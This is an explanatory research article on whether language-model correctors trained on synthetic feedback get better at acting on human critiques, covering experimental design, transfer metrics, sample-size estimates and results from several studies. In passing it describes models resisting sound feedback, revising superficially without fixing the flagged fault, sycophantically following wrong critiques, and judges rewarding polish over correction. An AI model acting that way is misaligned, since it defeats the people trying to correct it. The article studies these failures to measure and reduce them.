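# Do models trained on their own feedback get better at acting on human critiques?

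## What does it mean for a trained corrector to transfer to human critiques?

A corrector, which some researchers call a refiner, is a language model trained to improve drafts. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A corrector takes a task, a draft and usually some feedback, and writes a new version. The draft can be a summary, a computer program or a worked solution to a math problem, and it often comes from the same model. A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with a draft, and sometimes on how to fix it.

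A corrector transfers to human critiques if training on model-written critiques makes it better at acting on critiques written by people. Most correctors are trained on model-written critiques because human critiques are slow and expensive to collect, but many of the critiques they receive in use come from people. A better draft alone doesn't show transfer, because a corrector can improve a draft for reasons unrelated to the critique it received.

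In an early example from OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, critique such summaries and rewrite them. One passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and only its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The draft summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. Given a one-line critique that the summary should mention the video game, the model added it and left nearly everything else unchanged. Saunders and colleagues called rewriting an answer in response to a critique conditional refinement. They also trained direct refinement, in which the model has to improve an answer given the question but no critique.

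### The corrector as a formula

Write x for the task, y for the draft, f for the feedback and y′ for the revision. A corrector is then a conditional probability distribution,

p(y′ | x, y, f),

which gives the probability of each possible revision once the task, the draft and the feedback are fixed. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used nearly this notation. They kept the corrector separate from the generator, the model that writes the drafts, and showed that a small corrector could mend the output of a much larger generator. To train it they sampled many attempts at each task, scored them, and paired worse attempts with better ones, favouring pairs in which the score rose a lot and the text changed little. Feedback was optional, and in their main experiments f was simply empty.

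The same scheme is still in use. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator, a critic and a refiner, and compares the full chain with one without the critic, where the refiner sees only x and y.

Self-revision means improving a draft with no outside critique. This includes revising with an empty f and revising in response to a critique the model wrote of its own draft.

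### Where the feedback comes from

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through language, covers feedback from the model itself, a person, a tool and another model. What the feedback f can contain depends a good deal on its source.

Self-generated feedback is feedback that the model in training, or a copy of it, gives on its own drafts. In the best-known recipe, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts, critiques and revises under three different prompts, with no training. In one example, the draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model generates feedback that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 could replace it, and the revised program uses the formula.

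Synthetic feedback is any feedback that no person wrote, including self-generated feedback. In the experiments where Welleck and colleagues filled in f, they tried three kinds of synthetic feedback. For sentences that had to contain certain words, a template named the missing word. For offensive text, a scoring program supplied the attribute to reduce, such as profanity. For arithmetic problems, they showed the language model GPT-3 the faulty program and a correct solution and had it write a hint, such as to subtract 3.

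Human critiques come from either paid annotators or ordinary users. Saunders and colleagues hired annotators. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) searched logs of real conversations for places where users had corrected a chatbot unprompted, by rephrasing a request, pointing out an error or asking for clarification.

### Training on one distribution, use on another

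Training adjusts the model so that its revisions score well on average when the feedback is synthetic. Users instead experience how well it revises on average when people write the feedback. These averages could differ even if the tasks and drafts were identical, because human comments differ from synthetic ones in length, tone and content. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch between training and use a distribution shift.

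Some of what a model learns under S probably carries over, since both kinds of comment are about faults in drafts. How much carries over has to be measured, and a higher average under H would not settle it, because training can raise that average in three ways.

Training on its own feedback can make a model better at the task on its first try. The same weights often produce both drafts and revisions, so training on good revisions teaches the model to write that way from the start. Some methods aim for this. Tayal and colleagues note that early work on learning from critiques threw the critique away and trained only on the improved output. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a writing model to prefer its revised answers to its first ones, and its WritingBench score when writing without critiques rises from 72.33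 to 76.72.

Training can also make the model better at revising, whatever the critique contains. In the extreme case, p(y′ | x, y, f) is the same for every f. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this case. The only feedback in training was a phrase such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, and accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%. Welleck and colleagues compared correction with and without feedback on arithmetic problems. The generator alone solved 49.0% of the problems, a corrector with an empty f raised that to 74.3%, and a corrector with hints from GPT-3 reached 81.8%. Most of the gain therefore needed no feedback, and the 81.8% is probably inflated because GPT-3 had access to the answers.

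Finally, training can make the model better at using the critique's content, so that the revision y′ depends on the critique f as it should. For example, a comment on the date leads the model to change the date, and a different comment leads it to change something else. Only this kind of gain counts as transfer, and only when people write f. Measuring it requires comparing revisions of the same drafts made with and without the critique.

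One training run can produce all three gains together, so the final score is a poor guide to which of them occurred. There is some evidence that the abilities vary independently. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task, either independently or with feedback after each failure. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, success under the two regimes had a rank correlation of 0.68. Once they subtracted success on the first attempt, the correlation fell to −0.08, so a model's gain from extra independent attempts was almost unrelated to its gain from feedback. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show which ability a given kind of training improves.

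Training on self-generated feedback may not teach a corrector to use critiques. If the critic is the same model and sees only x and y, the model could in principle have worked out everything in f from x and y. A corrector can therefore do well in training by learning to find the faults itself, with little reliance on f. A hint from a model that has seen the correct answer adds outside information, as does a comment from a person who knows what the draft was for. In practice, a written critique may still help a model organise its revision, so training may not always lead the corrector to neglect f.

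### A summary with a wrong date

In an invented example, an article reports that a bridge opened in 1998, closed for repairs in 2009 and reopened in 2011. A model's draft summary gives 2009 as the opening year. A person reads it and types "wrong year". Asked to critique the same draft, a model writes two hundred words. It praises the structure, notes that the article gives 1998 for the opening and 2009 for the repairs, offers a replacement sentence, and suggests mentioning the cost and trimming the ending.

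A corrector trained on long critiques might respond to the two-word remark by adding the cost, trimming the ending and leaving 2009 in place. Many judges would prefer the new version, but it would do this without resolving the person's complaint. The corrector might instead check the draft against the article and write 1998. That would resolve the complaint, but the remark may not have caused the change, because the model might have done the same after "try again" or no comment at all.

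Changing the comment can show whether a corrector uses it or is only good at revising summaries. If the person instead types "give the year it reopened," a corrector that uses the comment writes 2011. One that is only good at revising corrects the opening year to 1998 again and returns a polished, accurate summary that isn't what the person asked for.

Both failures are plausible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers, for example by swapping a name or number or reversing cause and effect, and had models revise the damaged text with and without a comment on the fault. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the faults without a comment and 95.6% with one, so it would usually have made the repair anyway. The smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with one, so comments could make a much larger difference for it.

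The opposite failure, in which the model changes the draft but doesn't fix the problem, occurred in the *Seq@K* experiments. In one task, the model was supposed to give advice on side jobs and decline questions on other subjects. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each later attempt, the model still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. Yen and colleagues had another model check 842 revisions, and it rated 22% as satisfying none of the feedback and 44% as satisfying all of it. The feedback in those runs came from graders and models, so the figures don't directly measure how models respond to human critiques.

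A model may revise an answer correctly without any help from the critique it was given. For this reason, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision that follows it is correct and the critique also passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) gives related evidence that gains after feedback may not depend on what the feedback says. In that study, a reliable checker gave a model feedback on puzzles and planning problems, in some runs listing every error. Repeatedly asking the model the original question, with no revision, until the checker accepted an answer brought comparable gains.

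Critiques can make a large difference. Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts under four conditions. The WritingBench score rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic request for improvement, 0.55 with a critique meant for another draft, and 2.78 with a critique written for the draft in hand. Most of the gain in the last condition therefore came from the critique's content. But the critic had been trained to suit that particular reviser, so its comments were very different from a stranger's brief note, such as "wrong year".

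### Why the difference matters

People steer language models mostly with words. A programmer asks for a change, objects to part of the result and waits for a new version. Yen and colleagues call this loop the dominant way of using AI agents today. The objection often contains information that the model could not have found by rereading its own answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. A model that is good at self-revision might improve the recipe by adding more cheese, which would still leave it unsuitable for a vegan. The model can get better at writing recipes without becoming any easier to correct, and the same holds where the stakes are higher and the correction concerns something the model should stop doing.

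Acting well on a critique also means rejecting it when it is wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques as input may learn to follow them indiscriminately. Current models often make the opposite mistake. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents models that resist outside feedback, and changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly. The most promising next step it names is further training to make models more receptive, but its researchers lacked the computing power to do this properly.

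## What experiment would settle it, and why is it rarely run?

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to be more receptive to feedback, using only feedback written by models. To test whether the training carries over to human critiques, the laboratory can have the original and trained models revise the same set of faulty drafts. Each model revises every draft once without a critique, once with a critique from a model, and once with a critique from a person. If human critiques help the trained model more than they help the original, the training has transferred.

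A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses this whole design. Several use large parts of it, and the missing parts look affordable to add.

### Setting up the comparison

Both models have to revise the same drafts. Training often improves first drafts too, and the faults that survive in better drafts are probably harder to fix. If each model revised its own drafts, human critiques could seem to help the trained model less for that reason alone. Using the same drafts also saves money, because both models can use the same human critique of each draft. The drawback is that the trained model has to revise text it might no longer write.

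The no-critique condition needs care because even telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers, telling Qwen3-8B only that the answer was wrong raised its repair rate by about 10 points. In *MINT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked 20 language models. Even in their no-feedback condition, a simulated user answers a failed first attempt with "Your answer is wrong," so the gain they report from feedback is a gain over that verdict. A direct test could include baselines with and without the verdict, because neither needs a human critique.

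Testing the trained model on model-written critiques shows whether the training worked. If the model is no better at using those critiques than it was before training, a lack of improvement on human critiques means little, because there was no new skill to transfer.

A further control gives each model critiques written for other drafts, which match the real ones in length and tone but have the wrong content. Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah (2020) did this in *Speak to your Parser* with human comments on faulty database queries. Their corrector's accuracy fell from 25.2% to 5.6%, so it clearly depended on the comments' content. But a misplaced critique can also mislead. In the writing experiment by Kim and colleagues, critiques meant for other drafts led to less improvement than no critique, so this control can't replace the no-critique condition.

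Some of the drafts should be correct and paired with mistaken critiques. Otherwise, a model that follows every critique would get a perfect score. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models to use feedback from a simulated teacher. They ask whether such training could also encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts.

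Two more trained models would make the result easier to interpret. The first would train on the same tasks for as long, but with no critiques. Without it, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the feedback caused a change, since extra practice alone might have caused it. Klissarov and colleagues have such a control, a model that learned from single attempts at each problem.

The other extra model trains on human critiques and serves as a rough ceiling, since human critiques are scarce and a model with far more synthetic feedback might overtake it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, built something close to this model. They paid annotators to criticise chatbot answers and other annotators to rewrite the answers accordingly, then trained an editor on the results. They trained a second editor on the same data with the critiques removed. On a benchmark of hard prompts,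 the editor trained with critiques scored 86.4 and the one trained without them scored 84.5, each with a margin of about 1.5 points. On a benchmark of easy prompts, the editor trained with critiques scored lower, at 64.4 against 67.4. However, a model wrote all the critiques used at test time, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human-trained editor uses human critiques.

Who writes the critiques also matters. Elgohary and colleagues capped comments at 15 tokens, or roughly 15 words, while the HelpSteer3 annotators wrote 50 to 250 words and began with a set phrase about how helpful the answer was. A result for one kind of comment may not hold for the other, or for what ordinary users type.

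### Measuring the gain

Write P₀ for the share of drafts that a model fixes without a critique and P_H for the share it fixes with a human one. The feedback gain is the difference,

G = P_H − P₀,

and transfer is the change in that gain,

T = G(after training) − G(before training).

The same formulas with model-written critiques in place of human ones give the gain on the kind of feedback used in training.

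A model that fixes 90% of the drafts unaided can gain at most 10 points from critiques, however well it uses them. A second measure adjusts for this headroom by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

A = (P_H − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

The choice of measure can change which model appears to benefit more from critiques. On comments from real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the problems without the user's comment and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Qwen3-8B gained more percentage points (27 against 19), but Gemini 3 Flash made 63% of the improvement it could have made, compared with 36% for Qwen3-8B.

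A model can gain little from feedback even when it has room to improve. In the MINT benchmark, GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the tasks without feedback and 68.8% with it. The feedback came from GPT-4 itself, which may be why it didn't help.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show one model before training and two ways the training might turn out.

| | No critique | Human critique | Feedback gain | Headroom-adjusted gain |
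|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 17% |
| After training, without transfer | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 20% |
| After training, with transfer | 50% | 68% | 18 points | 36% |

In the middle row, the model has become better at self-revision. It fixes 10 points more of the drafts with or without human critiques, so the critiques add no more than they did before. If a study reported only success with human critiques, it would show a rise from 50% to 60%, and researchers might well call that better use of feedback. The bottom row shows transfer, because the critiques add 8 points more than they did before.

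The adjusted gain rises slightly even in the middle row, from 17% to 20%, but this is weak evidence. The adjustment assumes that critiques can help as much with the drafts a model can't fix alone after training as with those it couldn't fix before, which may not be true. The model learns to fix the easy drafts first, and the rest may be impossible to fix even with a critique, or may be the ones where a person knows something the model doesn't. The plain difference is the better main measure, with the adjusted gain as a check when the no-critique rate is high.

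Comparing the 8 points with the ceiling shows how much of the possible improvement synthetic feedback achieved. If a model trained on human critiques went from 50% without a critique to 74% with one, its gain would be 24 points, 14 more than the original model's. Synthetic feedback would then have produced 8 of those 14 points.

### How many drafts it takes

T combines four success rates, each with sampling error. A rate p measured on n drafts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is one half, at 1/(4n). If the four rates are independent and all near one half, their variances add up to about 1/n, so the standard error of T is about 1/√n, twice that of a single rate.

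For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are for passing the significance threshold and 0.84 for doing so four times out of five. For 8 points of transfer this gives

n = (2.8 / 0.08)² = 1,225 drafts.

Elgohary and colleagues report that their annotators took six minutes per comment on average, so 1,225 critiques would take about 120 hours. The HelpSteer3 format would probably take longer, and simpler tasks take less. Wang and colleagues estimate 96 seconds and 90 cents per comment for MINT. At that rate, the critiques would take 33 hours and cost about $1,100. To detect an effect of 4 points instead of 8, the laboratory would need four times as many drafts, or 4,900.

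The calculation overestimates the number of drafts needed because it treats the four rates as independent, when they come from the same drafts. Both models will fix an easy draft in every condition and a hopeless one in none, and these drafts cancel out when one rate is subtracted from another. If every pair of outcomes on a draft has the same correlation ρ, the variance of T falls from 1/n to (1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of drafts to about 610 and the work to about 60 hours.

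Real data suggest a saving of about this size. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample of 1,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B resolved 274 problems only when it saw the user's comment. The overall rates imply that it resolved about 4 only when it didn't see the comment. The gain on a single draft, which can be 1, 0 or −1, therefore has a variance of about 0.278 − 0.27², or 0.2. The variance for Gemini 3 Flash is nearly the same. If the gains before and after training both varied this much and were unrelated to each other, detecting 8 points of transfer would take about 500 drafts, or 50 hours. This estimate is rough, because some of the saving comes from success rates well away from one half and the published rates are rounded.

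Other complications raise the number again. If a handful of people write all the critiques, their habits affect many drafts, so 1,000 critiques from ten people provide less information than 1,000 from a thousand people. Two training runs with the same data can also produce somewhat different models. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), another study of training with a simulated teacher, repeats each run with three random seeds for this or a similar reason. Repeated runs need more computing time but no more human critiques, since every model can revise the same drafts. The same goes for sampling several revisions of each draft and averaging the results.

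Live tests with people are harder to make precise, because each person has a different conversation and no two models face the same draft. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, recruited 283 participants and had margins of error of about 4 points on each win rate. Since T has twice the standard error of a single rate, a test with as many observations in each condition would have a margin of about 8 points. It would barely detect an effect the size of the one in the invented example.

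### Why nobody seems to have run it

The closest studies each lack something different. Klissarov and colleagues compare models before and after training and control for extra practice, but a model writes all the feedback at test time. Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, add simulated comments to a corrector's training and test it on human ones, but have no condition without comments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have real users' comments, and revisions of the same drafts made without those comments, but don't train a model. Suh and colleagues train assistants on simulated users and test them on real people, but they measure which assistant people prefer, which doesn't show whether it makes better use of criticism.

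Researchers usually blame the cost. Yan and colleagues call human feedback data "prohibitively expensive" to rely on for training. That is a better reason to train on synthetic feedback than to avoid testing on human critiques. Even at six minutes a critique and the average US wage of about $35 an hour, the 1,225 critiques would cost about $4,300. The ceiling is the expensive part. Elgohary and colleagues' annotators worked through 5,409 examples, which would take about 540 hours at six minutes each, and HelpSteer3 drew on more than 7,000 annotators. But the formula for T doesn't involve the ceiling, so a laboratory could omit it and still learn whether there was any transfer.

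A stronger reason may be that model-written feedback is also much cheaper than human feedback at test time. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark for writing code in conversation, puts the cost of GPT-4o's feedback on 15,905 turns at $215, compared with an estimated $14,792 for human annotators. Model-written feedback is also easier to reproduce, because another group can run the same feedback model on its own drafts but would have to hire new people to get human feedback.

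The substitution rests on evidence that the two kinds of feedback work equally well, for which ConvCodeWorld cites MINT. In MINT, annotators judged 91.2% of GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as human ones, and GPT-3.5 solved 33.6% of tasks after a comment from GPT-4 and 32.7% after one from a person. But GPT-3.5 was the only model in that comparison, and it had no special training on model-written feedback. Such training could make a model respond better to model-written comments without changing how it responds to human ones. The two kinds of feedback would then no longer be interchangeable, and a benchmark that used only one of them would not detect the difference.

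Human critiques also go out of date. A critique describes the faults of one draft, and drafts from a different model have different faults. Yan and colleagues note that feedback collected in this way is "bound to a specific parser", the program that wrote the drafts. When Elgohary and colleagues tried their corrector on 179 faulty drafts from another parser, it fixed 14.6%, down from 25.2%. Some training methods therefore need new feedback repeatedly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure that samples new outputs from the current version of the model and collects expert comments on them. The expert in those experiments is another model, which can comment within minutes, while a panel of people would hold up the training.

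Fixed drafts avoid this problem for a single comparison, but as models improve, they can repair more of the old drafts unaided, which leaves less for a critique to add. Gemini 3 Flash already repaired most of the planted faults without being given a critique. A set of human critiques is therefore useful only for a short time, which makes it harder to justify paying for one.

The field's habits also help explain why this experiment is rare. Kim and colleagues observe that earlier researchers typically judged feedback by whether the critique sounded plausible or by how good the final revision was. Neither method requires researchers to produce a revision without a critique. For researchers who want the best score from a whole system, it matters little whether the improvement came from the critique or from a second attempt.

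The hardest problem is scoring the revisions. Software can check whether a revised math solution or program is right. Klissarov and colleagues keep to such tasks to avoid the ambiguity of judging other kinds, and *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* leaves subjective, open-ended tasks to future work. Many comments on essays, plans and advice have no such check, so researchers need a model or a person to decide whether the revision dealt with the comment, and automated judges have their own biases.

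Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how far their automated judge agreed with human annotators on whether a revision had dealt with the comment. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.81 for planted faults but a poor 0.24 for comments from real conversations. Relying on human judges is difficult too. The researchers found that people struggled to compare long revisions on unfamiliar subjects, and their annotators couldn't be sure that a revision had introduced no new errors.

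Scoring errors also mean the test needs more drafts. If a judge is wrong at random on one revision in ten, a true transfer of 8 points looks like 6.4, and the number of drafts needed rises from 1,225 to about 1,900. Errors that favour one condition are worse, because adding drafts doesn't remove them.

None of this prevents a test on math or code, where the critiques would cost a few thousand dollars and a program could score the revisions. A positive result would be evidence of transfer, but a negative one would be harder to extend to other work, because a person commenting on a program can often point to a failure that the model could have found by running it. With a speech, the person commenting may be the only source for what it was meant to do.

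## What does an outside critique add that another self-revision does not?

A model can learn from an outside comment that something is wrong with its draft, where the fault is, or how to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what comments add by having two models revise 3,000 drafts, once with a comment and once without.

### Planted faults and real complaints

Two thirds of the drafts contained errors added on purpose. The researchers took 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems, math questions and logic puzzles, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had Gemini 3 Flash make four damaged copies of each answer. In one copy, it swapped a cause and its effect, so that higher interest rates raised inflation rather than the reverse. In another, it left out an essential detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts deleted every account. In the other two, it replaced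 names and numbers or reversed conditions, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator. Annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and found that 92% were wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the comments on these drafts. It was told to keep them short, casual and "slightly lazy", like remarks typed on a phone. The comments are still synthetic feedback, and the model wrote them with exact information about what it had changed. In the main runs, they also include the correction.

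The other 1,000 drafts came from logs of real conversations, and real users wrote the comments. A model first dropped comments that reflected one user's taste or circumstances and kept the other 48%. This filter removes comments like the request for a vegan pasta recipe, so the results probably understate how much people's comments can add.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the drafts, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

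| Model and drafts | No comment | With comment | Feedback gain | Headroom-adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9 points | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35 points | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real comments | 70% | 89% | 19 points | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real comments | 26% | 53% | 27 points | 36% |

After adjusting for headroom, Gemini 3 Flash benefits more from feedback than the smaller Qwen3-8B, slightly on planted faults and by a wider margin on real comments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more, which is true in percentage points. On planted faults, Qwen3-8B gained almost four times as many points as Gemini 3 Flash.

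Relative to the room for improvement, real and synthetic comments help Gemini 3 Flash about equally, although the unadjusted gain from real comments is twice as large. For Qwen3-8B, the adjusted gain is 61% with synthetic comments and 36% with real ones. The smaller model can follow a stated correction nearly as well as the larger one, but it seems to get much less out of what users write. The paper's tables give slightly different figures for Qwen3-8B on planted faults, 49.2% and 80.8%, which would make the adjusted gain 62% instead of 61%.

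The figures for real comments are less reliable because the automated judge agreed poorly with human annotators in a check of 63 revisions. One likely reason is that a user who types "that is incorrect" doesn't say what would be correct, so the judge can detect whether the disputed part has changed, but not always whether the change is right. This favors revisions written with access to the comment, which would inflate the gains. Random judging errors would shrink them, so the true gains could be larger or smaller than 19 and 27 points.

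### Which part of a comment does the work

A comment that states the correction gives the model the answer. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also tried weaker comments on 400 of the damaged drafts. Qwen3-8B repaired 49.2% of the faults with no comment, 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when the comment named the problem without solving it, and 80.8% when the comment gave the correction. So about a third of the gain came from telling the model that its answer was wrong, and almost half came from the correction. For Gemini 3 Flash, each step added about 3 percentage points.

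With comments that only named the problem, Qwen3-8B made about 33% of the possible improvement, close to its 36% with real users' comments. Perhaps many real comments are also complaints that leave the model to find the solution.

The ability to use a comment also seems separate from the ability to repair a draft without one. In a smaller trial with about 400 drafts, GPT-OSS-20B repaired 48.5% of planted faults without comments, almost the same share as Qwen3-8B. With comments it repaired only 54.7%, a gain of 6 points, compared with 32 for Qwen3-8B.

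A comment might also help simply by making the model try something different. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) tested this on two real bugs from public software projects. A model first revised its own code for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests, until further rounds brought no improvement. The researchers continued from that point with different kinds of feedback, in five runs for each bug.

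The first bug was in a function that turns file sizes into readable text. The stuck code passed 14.3% of the hidden tests. That score did not change after another round of revision without feedback, or after a generic request to improve the code. Feedback meant for a different problem lowered it to 13.7%, while a report of the actual error raised it to 46.9%.

The second bug involved a space at the end of a file pattern, and the stuck code passed 40% of the tests. Generic and mismatched feedback again changed nothing. An error report raised the average to 52%, but the results ranged from a full repair to code that was worse than the original. When the feedback explained the root cause, the model's code passed every test in all five runs.

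The researchers chose these two bugs partly because the feedback had made an interesting difference, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about other bugs. But the pattern matches the results of the writing experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues also use a standard inequality to show how much a comment has to change the model's behaviour before it can help. Let p₁ be the probability that the model fixes the fault with the comment and p₀ the probability without it. Then

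p₁ − p₀ ≤ √(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the revisions the model might write with the comment and those it might write without it. D measures how different the two distributions are, and it is 0 if the comment changes nothing. For a gain of 35 points, D has to be at least 2 × 0.35², or about 0.25.

A large D doesn't guarantee a gain. For the first bug, generic feedback changed the code a good deal but didn't make it pass more tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment with scientific abstracts, comments on the wrong text changed the revision more than generic comments did, but neither improved it much. The researchers didn't estimate D in any of these experiments, so the results don't test the inequality, though it does explain them.

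### Why judges often prefer the revision that missed the fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions of each draft, as many evaluations do. On drafts with planted faults, the judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's revision written without the comment in 38% of cases and the one written with it in 27%; the rest were ties. On real conversations, it chose the revision written without the comment more often for both Gemini 3 Flash (55% to 33%) and Qwen3-8B (52% to 35%). It chose the revision written with the comment more often only for Qwen3-8B on drafts with planted faults (51% to 34%).

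This could explain an earlier negative result. In 2025, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi used a reward model, which scores answers, to compare answers that took a user's feedback into account with answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch scored higher, and the researchers concluded that user feedback was a noisy signal to learn from.

Such a preference can be reasonable if both revisions fix the fault and the preferred one reads better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the model fixed the fault with the comment but not without it. On planted faults, the judge chose the fixed version in 55% of 205 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of 574 for Qwen3-8B. On real conversations, it did so in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

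The judge can recognise these faults when the two texts differ in only one detail. Given an original answer and its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of damage. But two revisions can differ in dozens of details. Models that revised with a comment made more changes to facts, completeness and logic, while those that revised without one made more changes to tone and layout. The judge apparently gave the better presentation more weight than the remaining error.

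One way around this would be to polish the draft first and then apply the comment. When the researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Flash, the judge still preferred a second round of polishing to applying the comment, by 57% to 29%. In the 123 cases where only the version with the comment fixed the fault, the judge chose that version 34% of the time.

The judge may also miss the same faults as the model that wrote the revisions. To test this, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to judge revisions by Qwen3-8B. It chose the fixed version in 88% of cases where it could repair the fault unaided, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the comment itself. This doesn't prove that the two models share a specific weakness, because a fault that is hard to fix may be hard for any judge to notice. But it suggests that automated judges are least reliable on the drafts where a human comment helps most.

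Some of the apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels. Gemini 3 Flash repaired about 1,700 of the 2,000 planted faults without a comment. If the automated check wrongly failed just 3% of those repairs, around 50 of the 205 cases would contain two good revisions, and preferring either would be reasonable. The problem is probably worse for real conversations, where the check's results matched human judgments poorly, so the 34% is weaker evidence of bias than the 55%.

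The bias could also affect training. If a laboratory rewards a corrector according to a judge's preferences, a revision that improves the layout but ignores the comment may receive a higher reward than one that fixes the fault. The corrector's scores could then rise while its feedback gain fell. A test of transfer should therefore measure whether the revision fixed the fault separately from its general quality.

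### Why good feedback sometimes fails

Models fail to fix some drafts even when the comments are detailed and accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer to each question and explained another model's error without revealing the answer. Five models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received up to ten rounds of this feedback on nine sets of questions.

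The explanations helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But the models generally levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. Another model judged why Claude 3.7 still got questions wrong on four of the tests. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using sound feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

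Multiple-choice questions show how strong this resistance can be. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% when the only feedback was that its answers were wrong. A model that eliminated each rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt, but models often kept returning to the same one or two options. The researchers examined the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the length of the reasoning as possible causes, but none of these predicted which errors would persist. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

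Since a model wrote those explanations, some were unclear or wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoided this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) by having a program write the feedback. Their tasks had rules that a program can check, such as writing an exact number of words, putting given words in given places or keeping each sentence within a length limit. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke, along with how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise up to eight times.

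Among 19 models, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Resistance to feedback is therefore not inherent to language models, at least when a program can identify the exact fault. The study didn't test revision without the program's report, so it doesn't show how much of this success came from the feedback.

Better first drafts don't explain the differences. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same 240 drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, using the same feedback. Llama, the smaller model, was much better at acting on that feedback, meeting every requirement in 84.6% of cases compared with 15.8% for Qwen3.

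In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation often broke the repetition. When GLM-4 9B was stuck on the word-count task, the deletion made it 49 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next attempt, but only 5 points more likely to finish the task. As with the generic feedback on code, a new draft was often no better.

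### What training could change

The researchers in all these studies tested existing models and didn't train any of them to use feedback. Their results give a baseline for a trained corrector and show how much it could improve. With comments, Gemini 3 Flash already repairs 95.6% of planted faults. If its success without comments stayed the same, training could raise its feedback gain by at most 4.4 points, about half the effect in the earlier invented example. On real comments, Gemini 3 Flash could improve by up to 11 points and Qwen3-8B by up to 47. Some of that improvement may be impossible, because some comments don't contain enough information to solve the problem.

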